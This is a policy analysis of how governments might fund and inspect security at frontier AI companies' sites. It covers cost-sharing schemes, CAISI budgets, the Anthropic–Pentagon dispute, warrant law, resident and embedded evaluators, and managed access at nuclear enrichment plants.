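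Unlike an ordinary grant, the stake lets taxpayers gain if Intel's shares rise. But the government got no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also dropped conditions on a further $2.2 billion it had already paid, giving up its right to reclaim the money or take a share of profits on it.

On those terms, a government stake in an AI developer would not give inspectors access to its facilities. The developer could spend the money on chips unless a separate agreement reserved it for security. The government would also lose money on its shares if its inspectors published a damaging report. Equity makes more sense for rescuing a company that the state needs than for improving security at one that investors are already keen to fund.

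If the state wants full control, it can build its own site. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. A government-owned site would avoid the questions about ownership and access, but it would not make the models that companies train and keep at their own sites any safer.

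### One upgrade, paid for in three ways

Suppose, for illustration, that an upgrade costs $100 million to install and $20 million a year to run for five years. The total is $200 million, so this is a much smaller project than the earlier example, which cost that much every year.

The state could pay for the whole installation or split the cost equally with the company. It could also let the company recover 30% of all its costs through government contracts.

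| Illustrative figures over five years | The state pays | The company pays |
|---|---|---|
| State funds installation | $100 million | $100 million |
| State pays a 50% match on installation | $50 million | $150 million |
| Contracts recover 30% of all costs | $60 million | $140 million |

The match costs taxpayers the least, but the company will accept it only if it values the upgrade at $150 million or more. An official who chooses the match for its low cost may therefore get no upgrade. A company that values the upgrade at $145 million will turn down the match but accept the contract terms, under which its share is $140 million. If it values the upgrade at $120 million, the state has to fund the whole installation.

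The methods also divide the risk of higher costs differently. If running the equipment costs $30 million a year, the total rises to $250 million. Under the two methods that pay only for installation, the state's bill stays the same and the company pays the extra $50 million. Under the contracts, the state's 30% share rises from $60 million to $75 million. A company that pays all the running costs has a stronger reason to skimp on repairs or switch the equipment off.

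Under both installation methods, the state pays at the start, before it knows whether the company will keep the equipment running. If the company instead charges the installation to its contracts in equal parts over five years, its yearly cost is $40 million, of which the state pays $12 million. The state can then stop paying if the company stops doing the work, but the company has to find the first $100 million itself, which a small developer may be unable to do.

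### Paying the inspectors

Whoever pays an inspector may be able to influence what the inspector reports, so inspection needs its own funding. The American inspection systems for nuclear power and meat divide the cost in different ways.

By law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some activities that Congress excludes. The owner of a power reactor pays an annual fee of several million dollars, plus roughly $300 for each hour that the commission's staff spend on that owner's licences and inspections. The fees go to the Treasury, and Congress decides how much the commission can spend, so an owner can't punish a strict inspector by withholding payment.

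In the meat industry, taxpayers fund inspection during a plant's regular hours, and the plant pays for inspection during overtime and holidays. The plant therefore can't save money by resisting an ordinary visit. The weakness is that inspection depends on the annual budget. Plants can't legally operate without inspectors, and in 2013 automatic spending cuts threatened to furlough them. Congress had to find $55 million to keep them at work.

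Fees would be fairer to taxpayers, but companies would need a legal duty to pay them. A reactor owner pays because it can't run the reactor without a licence. An AI company that had volunteered for inspections could withdraw when it was billed, and the executive order of June 2026 rules out using its voluntary framework to create a licence. Fees would also fall on very few companies. If an inspection service cost $16 million a year and ten developers shared the bill, each would pay $1.6 million. If mergers and departures from frontier development left only five, each would pay $3.2 million. The nuclear industry has a similar problem when reactors close, and Congress has capped the annual fee for those still running.

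The meat industry's way of dividing costs is probably the better model for a voluntary programme. Taxpayers could fund a fixed number of inspection days a year at each site, including any surprise visits. The company would pay for extra work it caused, such as a second visit after a failed check or an urgent inspection before a product launch. The agency should collect the payment and choose the inspector, so that the company never hires its own inspector.

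CAISI would be an obvious home for such inspectors, but its budget is tiny. Federal Budget IQ quotes the budget agreement for fiscal 2026, which gave it "up to" $10 million. That was no more than in either of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Several people have proposed raising it:

| Source of the figure | Amount for CAISI per year | Status |
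|---|---|---|
| Budget agreement for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | In force for fiscal 2026 |
| House bill H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Passed in committee, June 2026 |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Request to Congress |
| Fist and colleagues | At least $84 million | Think-tank proposal |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House bill's $20 million would be for 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment to make it $100 million but withdrew it. He later estimated that CAISI would need "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop. The draft act, which he also helped to lead, would authorise that sum for three years, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Authorisation only permits Congress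 to provide the money, and CAISI can't use it to hire anyone until Congress does so in a spending law.

The President's request for fiscal 2027 is far below $100 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, shows CAISI growing from $11 million to $28 million. The $11 million is slightly above the $10 million in the budget agreement. The request would also cut the rest of NIST, which may make it harder to pass unchanged. Congress had not passed any regular spending bill for fiscal 2027 when the year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). In early December 2026, the government was still running on a temporary budget that expires on 11 December, so CAISI had no settled budget for the year.

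Most of these sums are for testing models and advising the government. A more ambitious plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would spend $155 million to $275 million setting up an enlarged CAISI, then $67 million to $155 million a year running it. The plan includes secure computing facilities, but the government would own them.

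Site inspection would need additional money. For example, if ten sites each needed four inspectors, and each inspector cost $400,000 a year including travel, training and security clearance, the total would be $16 million a year. That is more than CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026 and more than half of what the President requested for 2027.

Even with the money, the agency might struggle to hire. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most government workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Short stints would bring in people who know how AI sites work, but some of them would later work for the companies they had inspected. The agency could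 require them to wait a year or two first, though that would make the posts harder to fill.

### What dependence can cost a company

When a company relies on public money, officials can pressure it, including over matters unrelated to security. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how far such pressure can go. It was about how the military could use Anthropic's models, not how the company protected them.

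Anthropic was one of the four companies that won Pentagon contracts in 2025. Its terms barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 it told Anthropic that it could lose its contract and be labelled a supply chain risk if it did not agree (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, Associated Press). Officials also raised the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence.

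The Pentagon said it had no interest in either of the banned uses, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. It later argued in court that it could not rely on a company that might disable or alter a model during a conflict.

Anthropic said that current AI was not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also said that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated its model as essential to national security. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, refused to drop the two limits.

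After the deadline passed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. The label threatened both its own contract and its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. A judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation. In May the Pentagon left Anthropic out of new agreements with eight companies. In October the company was still seeking a rehearing by the full appeals court, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

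A leading AI company could survive losing a contract of up to $200 million, but the loss would matter more if the contract also paid for security. In the illustrative upgrade, the state pays $12 million a year through contracts. If it cancelled them after two years, the company would have received $24 million of the $60 million it expected. It would have to find the other $36 million to keep the equipment running, because its models would be just as attractive to thieves as before.

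The state would lose too, because the duties in section 1513 apply only to companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon. A developer that the Pentagon cuts off may no longer have to meet them. If contracts were the government's only means of improving security, a quarrel over surveillance could leave one of the world's most capable models outside the scheme.

Smaller conditions can also build up. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon issued standard contract terms to enforce the President's order against "woke" AI. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that a model's output may have broken the rules. President Trump has also directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information and to coordinate with it on those requests, according to Defense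 Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. This directive could make it harder for a congressional committee to find out whether a security programme was working.

A company can protect itself by keeping security money and model sales in separate agreements. The security agreement could list the only grounds for ending the payments immediately, such as fraud or a failure to do the work, and require six months' notice for anything else. At $12 million a year, the government would pay $6 million over the notice period, which would give the company some time to take over the bill. The government might resist, because it usually keeps the right to end a contract whenever it likes. But it also has a reason to agree, because it is paying to protect people outside the company, who need that protection whether or not the company and the Pentagon are on good terms.

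## Agreeing what the government may see and do

Paying for security at a private facility doesn't give the government permission to inspect it. For that the government needs an access right, which is an enforceable entitlement to enter a site, see records, interview staff or test systems. It can negotiate this right with the company, attach it to a grant or contract, or create it by law. In practice, these options differ mainly in what happens if the company refuses access.

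### Agreement, condition or law

A company that refuses access under a voluntary agreement usually loses only goodwill. Many of these agreements are memorandums that neither side can enforce in court. Even a binding agreement gives the government little leverage, because the usual remedy for a broken contract is compensation, and the government loses little more than the inspectors' travel costs when a visit is cancelled. But officials can sign a voluntary agreement in weeks, without waiting for Congress.

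Making access a condition of funding works better because the company wants the money. Standard federal grant rules, which agencies can apply to companies, let officials and auditors see records related to the grant and interview staff about them. If the recipient refuses, the agency can hold back payments, end the grant or bar the recipient from future awards. But these rules don't give officials a right to walk through a server hall, so an AI security grant would have to add one.

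The Supreme Court has allowed inspection as a condition of receiving public money. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), it let New York stop a mother's welfare payments after she refused a caseworker's home visit. A condition is easiest to defend when it relates to what the money buys. Officials who paid for cameras can reasonably ask to see them, but they would struggle to justify demanding the company's research notes.

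A condition loses its force once the company has received all the money, unless the company must repay some of it for breaking the condition. For example, the state might pay $100 million for equipment that the company promises to run and open to inspection for five years, with the repayable amount falling by $20 million each year. If the company shut inspectors out after two years, it would owe $60 million. Officials should also agree on inspectors' access before the first payment, because Russia sometimes kept American teams out of buildings that the MPC&A programme wanted to secure.

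A law can bind companies that want nothing from the government. A company that refuses access can face a fine, a court order or the loss of a licence. A reactor owner who locked out Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors would risk losing the licence to run the reactor. AI companies have no such licence to lose, so Congress would have to choose another penalty. It would also have to respect the constitutional limits on searches.

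### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Inspectors don't need a warrant if the company consents, but the company can consent only to searches of what it controls.

The leading case on refusing an inspection began in 1975, when a federal workplace safety inspector visited a plumbing and electrical firm in Pocatello, Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, wouldn't let the inspector into the working areas without a warrant. The safety law allowed inspections without one, but the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that this part of the law was unconstitutional.

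The Court also made the warrant easy to get. An inspector doesn't need evidence that the firm has broken a rule, only proof that the firm was chosen under a neutral plan. The inspector can apply without telling the owner and then return unannounced. An AI law could therefore enter every covered site in an annual draw, and a judge could issue warrants for the sites drawn. Refusing entry would then only delay an inspection, but someone can delete a computer log in seconds, so the law should also forbid a company that has refused entry from altering the relevant records while the inspector seeks a warrant.

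Some industries have less protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987) police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law on businesses that dismantle cars, and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the search because junkyards were a "closely regulated" business and the law met three tests:

1. The state had a substantial interest in regulating the trade.
2. Searches without a warrant were necessary to make the regulation work.
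3. The law told owners to expect inspections and limited their time, place and scope, so it was an adequate substitute for a warrant.

An AI site probably wouldn't count as closely regulated today. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, even though they need licences and follow many rules, and frontier AI is far less regulated than hotels.

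The industry's newness wouldn't by itself rule out inspections without a warrant, however. When the Court allowed such inspections of mines in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), it said that a new industry could also qualify if it was dangerous enough, and gave nuclear power as an example. The government could argue the same about a site whose model, if stolen, might help someone build a weapon. But Congress would first have to pass detailed rules with a regular inspection programme, and a court might still disagree. Anyone drafting a law now should assume that inspectors will need a warrant if the company refuses to let them in.

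A law that forces a company to admit an inspector could face a Fourth Amendment challenge even if the inspector is private. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests by private railways because federal rules required or encouraged the tests.

### Access to a model and access to a site

Most current arrangements give the government access to models. An evaluator with model access can question a model remotely to find out whether it will help someone attack a power grid, but cannot learn from this who could steal the weights. Site access means entering buildings, reading security logs, talking to staff and testing defences.

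The terms that CAISI's parent agency has published give CAISI access only to models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* describes them as memorandums of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

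The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also cover testing before and after release, along with joint research. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement mentions neither a right to enter a data centre nor a penalty for withholding a model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much access the companies give.

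Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary framework in June 2026, also concerns models. A developer may ask the government whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that this access comes with requirements on insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. An earlier plan had a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

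The order sets no penalty for refusing, and it rules out using the framework as a licence. Mondaq nevertheless expects that participation may become nearly compulsory, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that companies also can't opt out of the NSA's classified assessments of what models can do, and that the agency need not tell them the results.

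Six companies made a broader promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Each agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator check its controls and an independent board committee oversee them. The accord is voluntary and does not set up a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor might well enter a site under the accord, but on terms the company had negotiated.

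Of the American proposals discussed here, the *FRONTIER Act* comes closest to a legal right of site access. Members of both parties introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Its strictest duties would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to retain a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

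The verifier could demand unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems, as far as its work reasonably required them. It would check how well the company controlled catastrophic risks, including the theft of model weights. At least every six months, it would report to the company and the department at the same time. The company could set narrow security rules for the verifier's visits, but the verifier would have to disclose any rule that materially limited its work.

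A company that refused would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to comply. Federal officials could order an extra assessment at any time and see the unredacted reports and supporting material, but the bill gives them no right to enter the site themselves.

The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties could cause legal trouble because they could start building up before any court had heard the company's objection. In *Patel* the Court said that a hotel owner must have a chance to challenge a demand for records before facing a penalty for refusing it. Congress could fix this problem by suspending the penalties while a judge considered a prompt challenge.

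The bill has not passed. In November 2026, Politico reported that one of its two lead sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

Whether private verifiers are the right choice is also unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another proposed framework, argues that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. That framework would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release, but a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that CAISI's staffing would limit how strong the check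 could be.

The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission's AI Office demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If those are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the office can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers that refuse these demands. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

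These powers over models don't include a right to enter a data centre, even though the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to protect the physical infrastructure as well as the model. The AI Office can ask for documents about that protection. When a company builds AI products on its own model, the Office also has the powers of a product safety authority over those products, including unannounced visits. Those powers are of little use for a training site in Texas, because European officials can't enter it without permission.

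| Arrangement | Access to models | Access to sites | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Before and after release | None in the published terms | No published penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None | No penalty, but possible scrutiny |
| White House Accord | Whatever the company agrees with its auditor | Whatever the company agrees with its auditor | No legal penalty |
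| FRONTIER Act (not law) | Licensed private verifier | Licensed private verifier, where its work requires it | Up to $1 million a day per violation, and a possible court order |
| EU AI Act | AI Office or its experts | None under the powers over models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A government that wants to inspect security at an American site would have to negotiate access now, most easily as a condition of funding, or wait for a new law.

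### Visiting or staying

Inspectors can visit a few times a year or work at the site permanently. American nuclear plants have both kinds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began posting resident inspectors to reactors in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Most plants have at least two resident inspectors, and specialists visit to examine subjects that the residents can't cover alone.

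The commission's rules have required plant owners to give resident inspectors free office space and the same unfettered access as regular employees. They have also forbidden staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors can therefore turn up during a night shift or watch a repair that a visiting team would only read about.

Stationing inspectors at sites permanently costs more than sending them periodically. In the earlier illustration, with ten sites and a cost of $400,000 a year per inspector, two resident inspectors at each site would cost $8 million a year. Teams of four visiting each site for two weeks twice a year would use 160 working weeks. Doubling that to cover preparation and reports gives 320 weeks. That would require eight inspectors working 40 weeks a year each, at a total cost of $3.2 million a year.

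The cheaper scheme would miss many short lapses. If someone turns off a limit on outgoing data for three weeks, and inspectors visit for two weeks out of every 26, the lapse overlaps with a visit about 19% of the time. The chance could be lower if someone times the lapse to avoid the inspectors. Visits work better for things that change slowly, such as walls, locks and the layout of a network.

Resident inspectors can also miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The Government Accountability Office later found that the commission's inspectors had known of signs of the leak but not recognised their importance. The inspectors needed to know what the signs meant, which more hours on site would not have taught them.

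An AI site also differs from a reactor because much of the activity that matters can't be seen from inside the building. A resident inspector in a server hall would mostly see racks and cables, while an engineer in another city could be changing who can read the weights. One company may also use many data centres. It probably makes more sense to place a resident inspector with the company's central security team, with permission to read its logs, and to send visiting inspectors to the data centres.

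### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Amodei made a similar proposal that each frontier company give a permanent team of outside evaluators "employee-like access", so they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company did what it claimed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI promised to give evaluators the same access. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei asked Congress to make embedded evaluators one of five principles for AI legislation, alongside mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed private bodies.

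In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Under the terms described in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted text.

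Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

The METR deal shows that a leading developer can admit outsiders without stopping work. It is much weaker evidence about site security, because a desk in Anthropic's offices and an account on its systems do not give access to a data centre run by a cloud company. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the access but argues that the companies have not provided everything they promised by calling it "employee-like", because protecting their intellectual property makes such access expensive and annoying to provide.

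Fist and colleagues, who proposed the direct contracts for CAISI, also want it to place its own staff inside the companies. A company presumably couldn't choose or dismiss government staff, and they could hold security clearances and compare what they saw with secret intelligence. An intelligence warning about a particular type of attack would be far more useful to someone who could immediately look for it in the company's logs. But some companies would trust a nonprofit more than an agency that also buys their products and regulates their exports. CAISI staff could therefore check defences against foreign states while outside evaluators check the company's safety practices.

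### Residents who grow too close to their hosts

An inspector who works beside the same people every day may start to see problems as they do. Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its bank supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and quoted one employee who had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks.

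The simplest remedy is to rotate inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has generally limited a resident inspector's posting at one plant to seven years. It has also sent resident inspectors to other plants for comparison and had supervisors visit to check their objectivity. Each new inspector needs months to learn the site. But AI companies replace their equipment more often than nuclear plants do, so an inspector's knowledge goes out of date sooner, and a limit of two or three years may be better there.

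Rotating inspectors between companies can make it harder for each company to protect its secrets. AI companies fear that embedded evaluators will carry ideas to rivals, and one measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working at two companies at once, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. An inspector could still move to a rival later. A break of several months between companies would give some of the secrets time to become outdated, but a government would have to pay the inspector to do other work in the meantime.

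Inspectors may also be lenient towards a company they hope to work for. The lead federal examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington retired in 2002 and went to work for the bank. After a Senate investigation into the bank's failure to stop money laundering, Congress required senior examiners to wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they had recently overseen. An AI programme could copy that rule and also ban inspectors from owning shares in the company, which matters more when the company is about to go public.

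Financial ties to an AI company can compromise a whole inspection organisation. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such ties. These ties are another reason for a public programme to choose and pay the inspectors itself.

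Residents also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, staff who have read about the case may be reluctant to speak. Federal rules forbid nuclear companies from punishing workers for giving safety information to the commission, and an access agreement should include a similar ban.

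### A model access schedule

The access schedule is the part of a funding agreement that lists what inspectors may do. The illustrative schedule below goes with a $100 million grant for hardware that caps outgoing data at 10 megabits per second. The developer, the cloud company and the landlord would all sign it.

| Term | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To check for five years that the cap works and covers every machine that stores the weights. Officials may not use the findings for anything else, except to report a crime or an immediate danger. |
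| Areas | The listed server halls, network rooms, loading dock and security control room. Other customers' equipment is excluded. |
| Records and staff | Twelve months of network settings, entry logs and incident reports. Inspectors may interview staff without a manager present, and the company may not punish anyone for answering. |
| Notice | Three days for two routine visits a year. One hour for up to two surprise visits a year. |
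| Inspectors | No more than four, from a list the company has seen in advance. The company may object to a name for a stated conflict of interest, but may not choose a replacement. |
| Testing | Inspectors may try to send dummy files past the cap. They may not copy real weights or interrupt a training run. |
| Disputes | The lead inspector and site manager have two hours to agree. A named technical arbitrator then decides within two days, while the company preserves the records. |
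| Refusal | Payments stop after two days. After 30 days the company must repay the part of the grant that covers the remaining years. |

The purpose should be narrow enough that the company can predict what inspectors will ask for. A clause about "AI security" in general could let an official turn a visit about network cables into an inquiry into how the company trains its models. Limiting the use of the findings also stops another agency from using them against the company in a contract dispute. The exception for crimes and immediate dangers is necessary because no one can expect an inspector to ignore evidence of a theft.

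The right notice period depends on how quickly someone could hide a problem. Nobody can build a missing wall in three days, so inspectors lose little by announcing a visit to check walls that far ahead. An employee could unplug a cable that bypasses the cap in a minute, so the schedule also needs surprise visits. An hour's notice gives the company time to find an escort and check the inspectors' identities, but it is also enough time to unplug the cable. Inspectors should therefore compare the network's records from before the call with what they find on arrival.

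The test needs a number that both sides can check. A working cap lets through at most 4.5 gigabytes in an hour. If inspectors send dummy data for an hour and 40 gigabytes arrive at the other end, the cap has failed, regardless of its settings. They should repeat the test from several machines, because a cap on one route doesn't limit traffic on another.

Disputes need short deadlines because evidence can disappear. Most will be about whether a room or record falls within the agreed purpose of the inspection, and a technical arbitrator can often settle that without seeing much of what the company wants to hide. The two sides should name the arbitrator when they sign the agreement, since they are unlikely to agree on one during a dispute.

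The schedule should also distinguish a refusal from a reasonable delay. If a fire alarm goes off or the company is fighting a cyberattack, the site manager could postpone the visit once, for up to 24 hours, and give the reason in writing. A second postponement would count as a refusal.

If the company refuses to admit inspectors after two years, it would have to repay $60 million, as in the earlier example. That is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and it might gladly pay that to keep inspectors from seeing something embarrassing. A grant condition can recover the public's money, but it can't force a rich company to let inspectors in. If the government must be able to enter without the company's consent, it needs a law that lets a judge order entry.

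## Protecting company secrets during an inspection

A company will admit inspectors more readily if it knows what information they could take away. An AI company has reason to worry that an inspector might leak a secret to a rival, or resign and go to work for one. A journalist or competitor might also obtain the inspector's report through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the American public-records law. Another agency might use the findings for its own purposes, such as an export case or a contract dispute.

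These worries are reasonable. An inspector could learn a training method without copying a file, and governments have misused inspections before. In 1999 American officials admitted that US intelligence had spied on Iraq under cover of United Nations weapons inspections.

The usual way to protect company secrets during an inspection is managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits, such as covered equipment or fixed routes. These limits hide the secrets but still let inspectors check what they need to check. Inspectors have worked under such limits at commercial uranium plants since the 1980s and at private chemical plants since the 1990s.

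### Uranium enrichment plants

Power reactors usually run on uranium containing less than 5% uranium-235, while bombs need about 90%. The same gas centrifuges can make both. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, therefore has to know what happens inside commercial enrichment plants. The owners want to hide their centrifuges because a visitor who understood the design could help a competitor, or a country that wants a bomb, to copy it.

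In an interview published by PNNL, *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, a former IAEA official recalls that IAEA inspectors asked to enter the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands and were refused. The inspectors could work outside the plant, but from there they could not rule out that someone was diverting uranium or enriching it too far.

Arguments over access delayed a standard method of inspecting centrifuge plants for more than a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017). In November 1980 six countries with centrifuge technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) set up the project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were partners in enrichment but struggled to agree. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that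 the Dutch would make their own deal for the plant at Almelo. The developer, cloud company and landlord at an AI site could disagree in the same way.

*Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), an American paper for the talks, shows how to look for a compromise. It combined what inspectors had to confirm, above all that a plant was not making highly enriched uranium, with possible instruments and ways of using them. This gave 290 combinations, which it narrowed to 84 feasible ones and then to ten strategies. In the most open arrangement, inspectors would carry their own radiation detectors through the plant. In the most closed, plant staff would carry sealed detectors while the inspectors waited outside. That would protect secrets well, but the inspectors would need some way to know where each detector was and whether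 the staff were using it properly, which the paper warned might not be feasible.

After two and a half years, the project chose limited-frequency unannounced access, which Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, describes as the best solution for commercial plants. It lets inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times a year. According to Boyer (2014), in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, the plant must admit inspectors within two hours of a request, and smaller plants receive 4 to 12 of these visits a year.

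The inspectors can do their job without seeing inside a centrifuge or learning what it is made of. Making bomb-grade uranium in a plant built for reactor fuel normally means changing the pipes between groups of centrifuges, so inspectors compare the pipes with photographs of the layout they have already verified. The IAEA also lets them measure radiation, check seals and take samples, including swabs that can pick up traces of highly enriched uranium. Two hours' notice gives the operator time to cover a sensitive machine, but probably not to put a rebuilt hall back as it was.

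Under the standard IAEA agreement, each side pays its own expenses. The IAEA's member countries therefore pay for the inspectors and their instruments, while the plant and its government pay for escorts and preparation. If the IAEA asks for something unusually expensive, it refunds the cost, provided it agreed to beforehand.

This method has a weakness between visits. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) calculates that a cheating operator who rearranged one-eighth of a plant large enough to fuel about 30 reactors could make enough material for roughly 17 bombs a month. The paper suggests adding instruments that each send only two bits of information every six hours. One bit would show whether the instrument was working, and the other whether a person needed to come and look.

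Each instrument would send a single byte a day, which would reveal almost nothing about the plant's technology. An operator could still defeat several of the instruments by telling the IAEA that part of the plant was closed for maintenance. Goldston and colleagues therefore also suggest cameras with software that reports changes to the pipes without releasing the pictures. They stress that false alarms would have to be extremely rare, because each one could send inspectors to a plant unnecessarily.

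Managed access has a more exact meaning in the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA access to more places than the older rules did. A government can ask for limits to protect commercial secrets, but under the protocol's model text, the limits must still allow "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Britain, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, accepted a narrower duty. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom* (2024) requires only that inspectors be able to resolve questions and inconsistencies in the information Britain has declared. Inspectors working under that text could confirm less, even if the same equipment were covered and the same rooms locked. An AI agreement should therefore state the minimum that inspectors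 must be able to establish, as well as what the company may hide.

The British protocol has other terms that would suit an AI site. The IAEA must give its reasons for a visit in writing, and British officials may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them. If Britain cannot provide access to certain places, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

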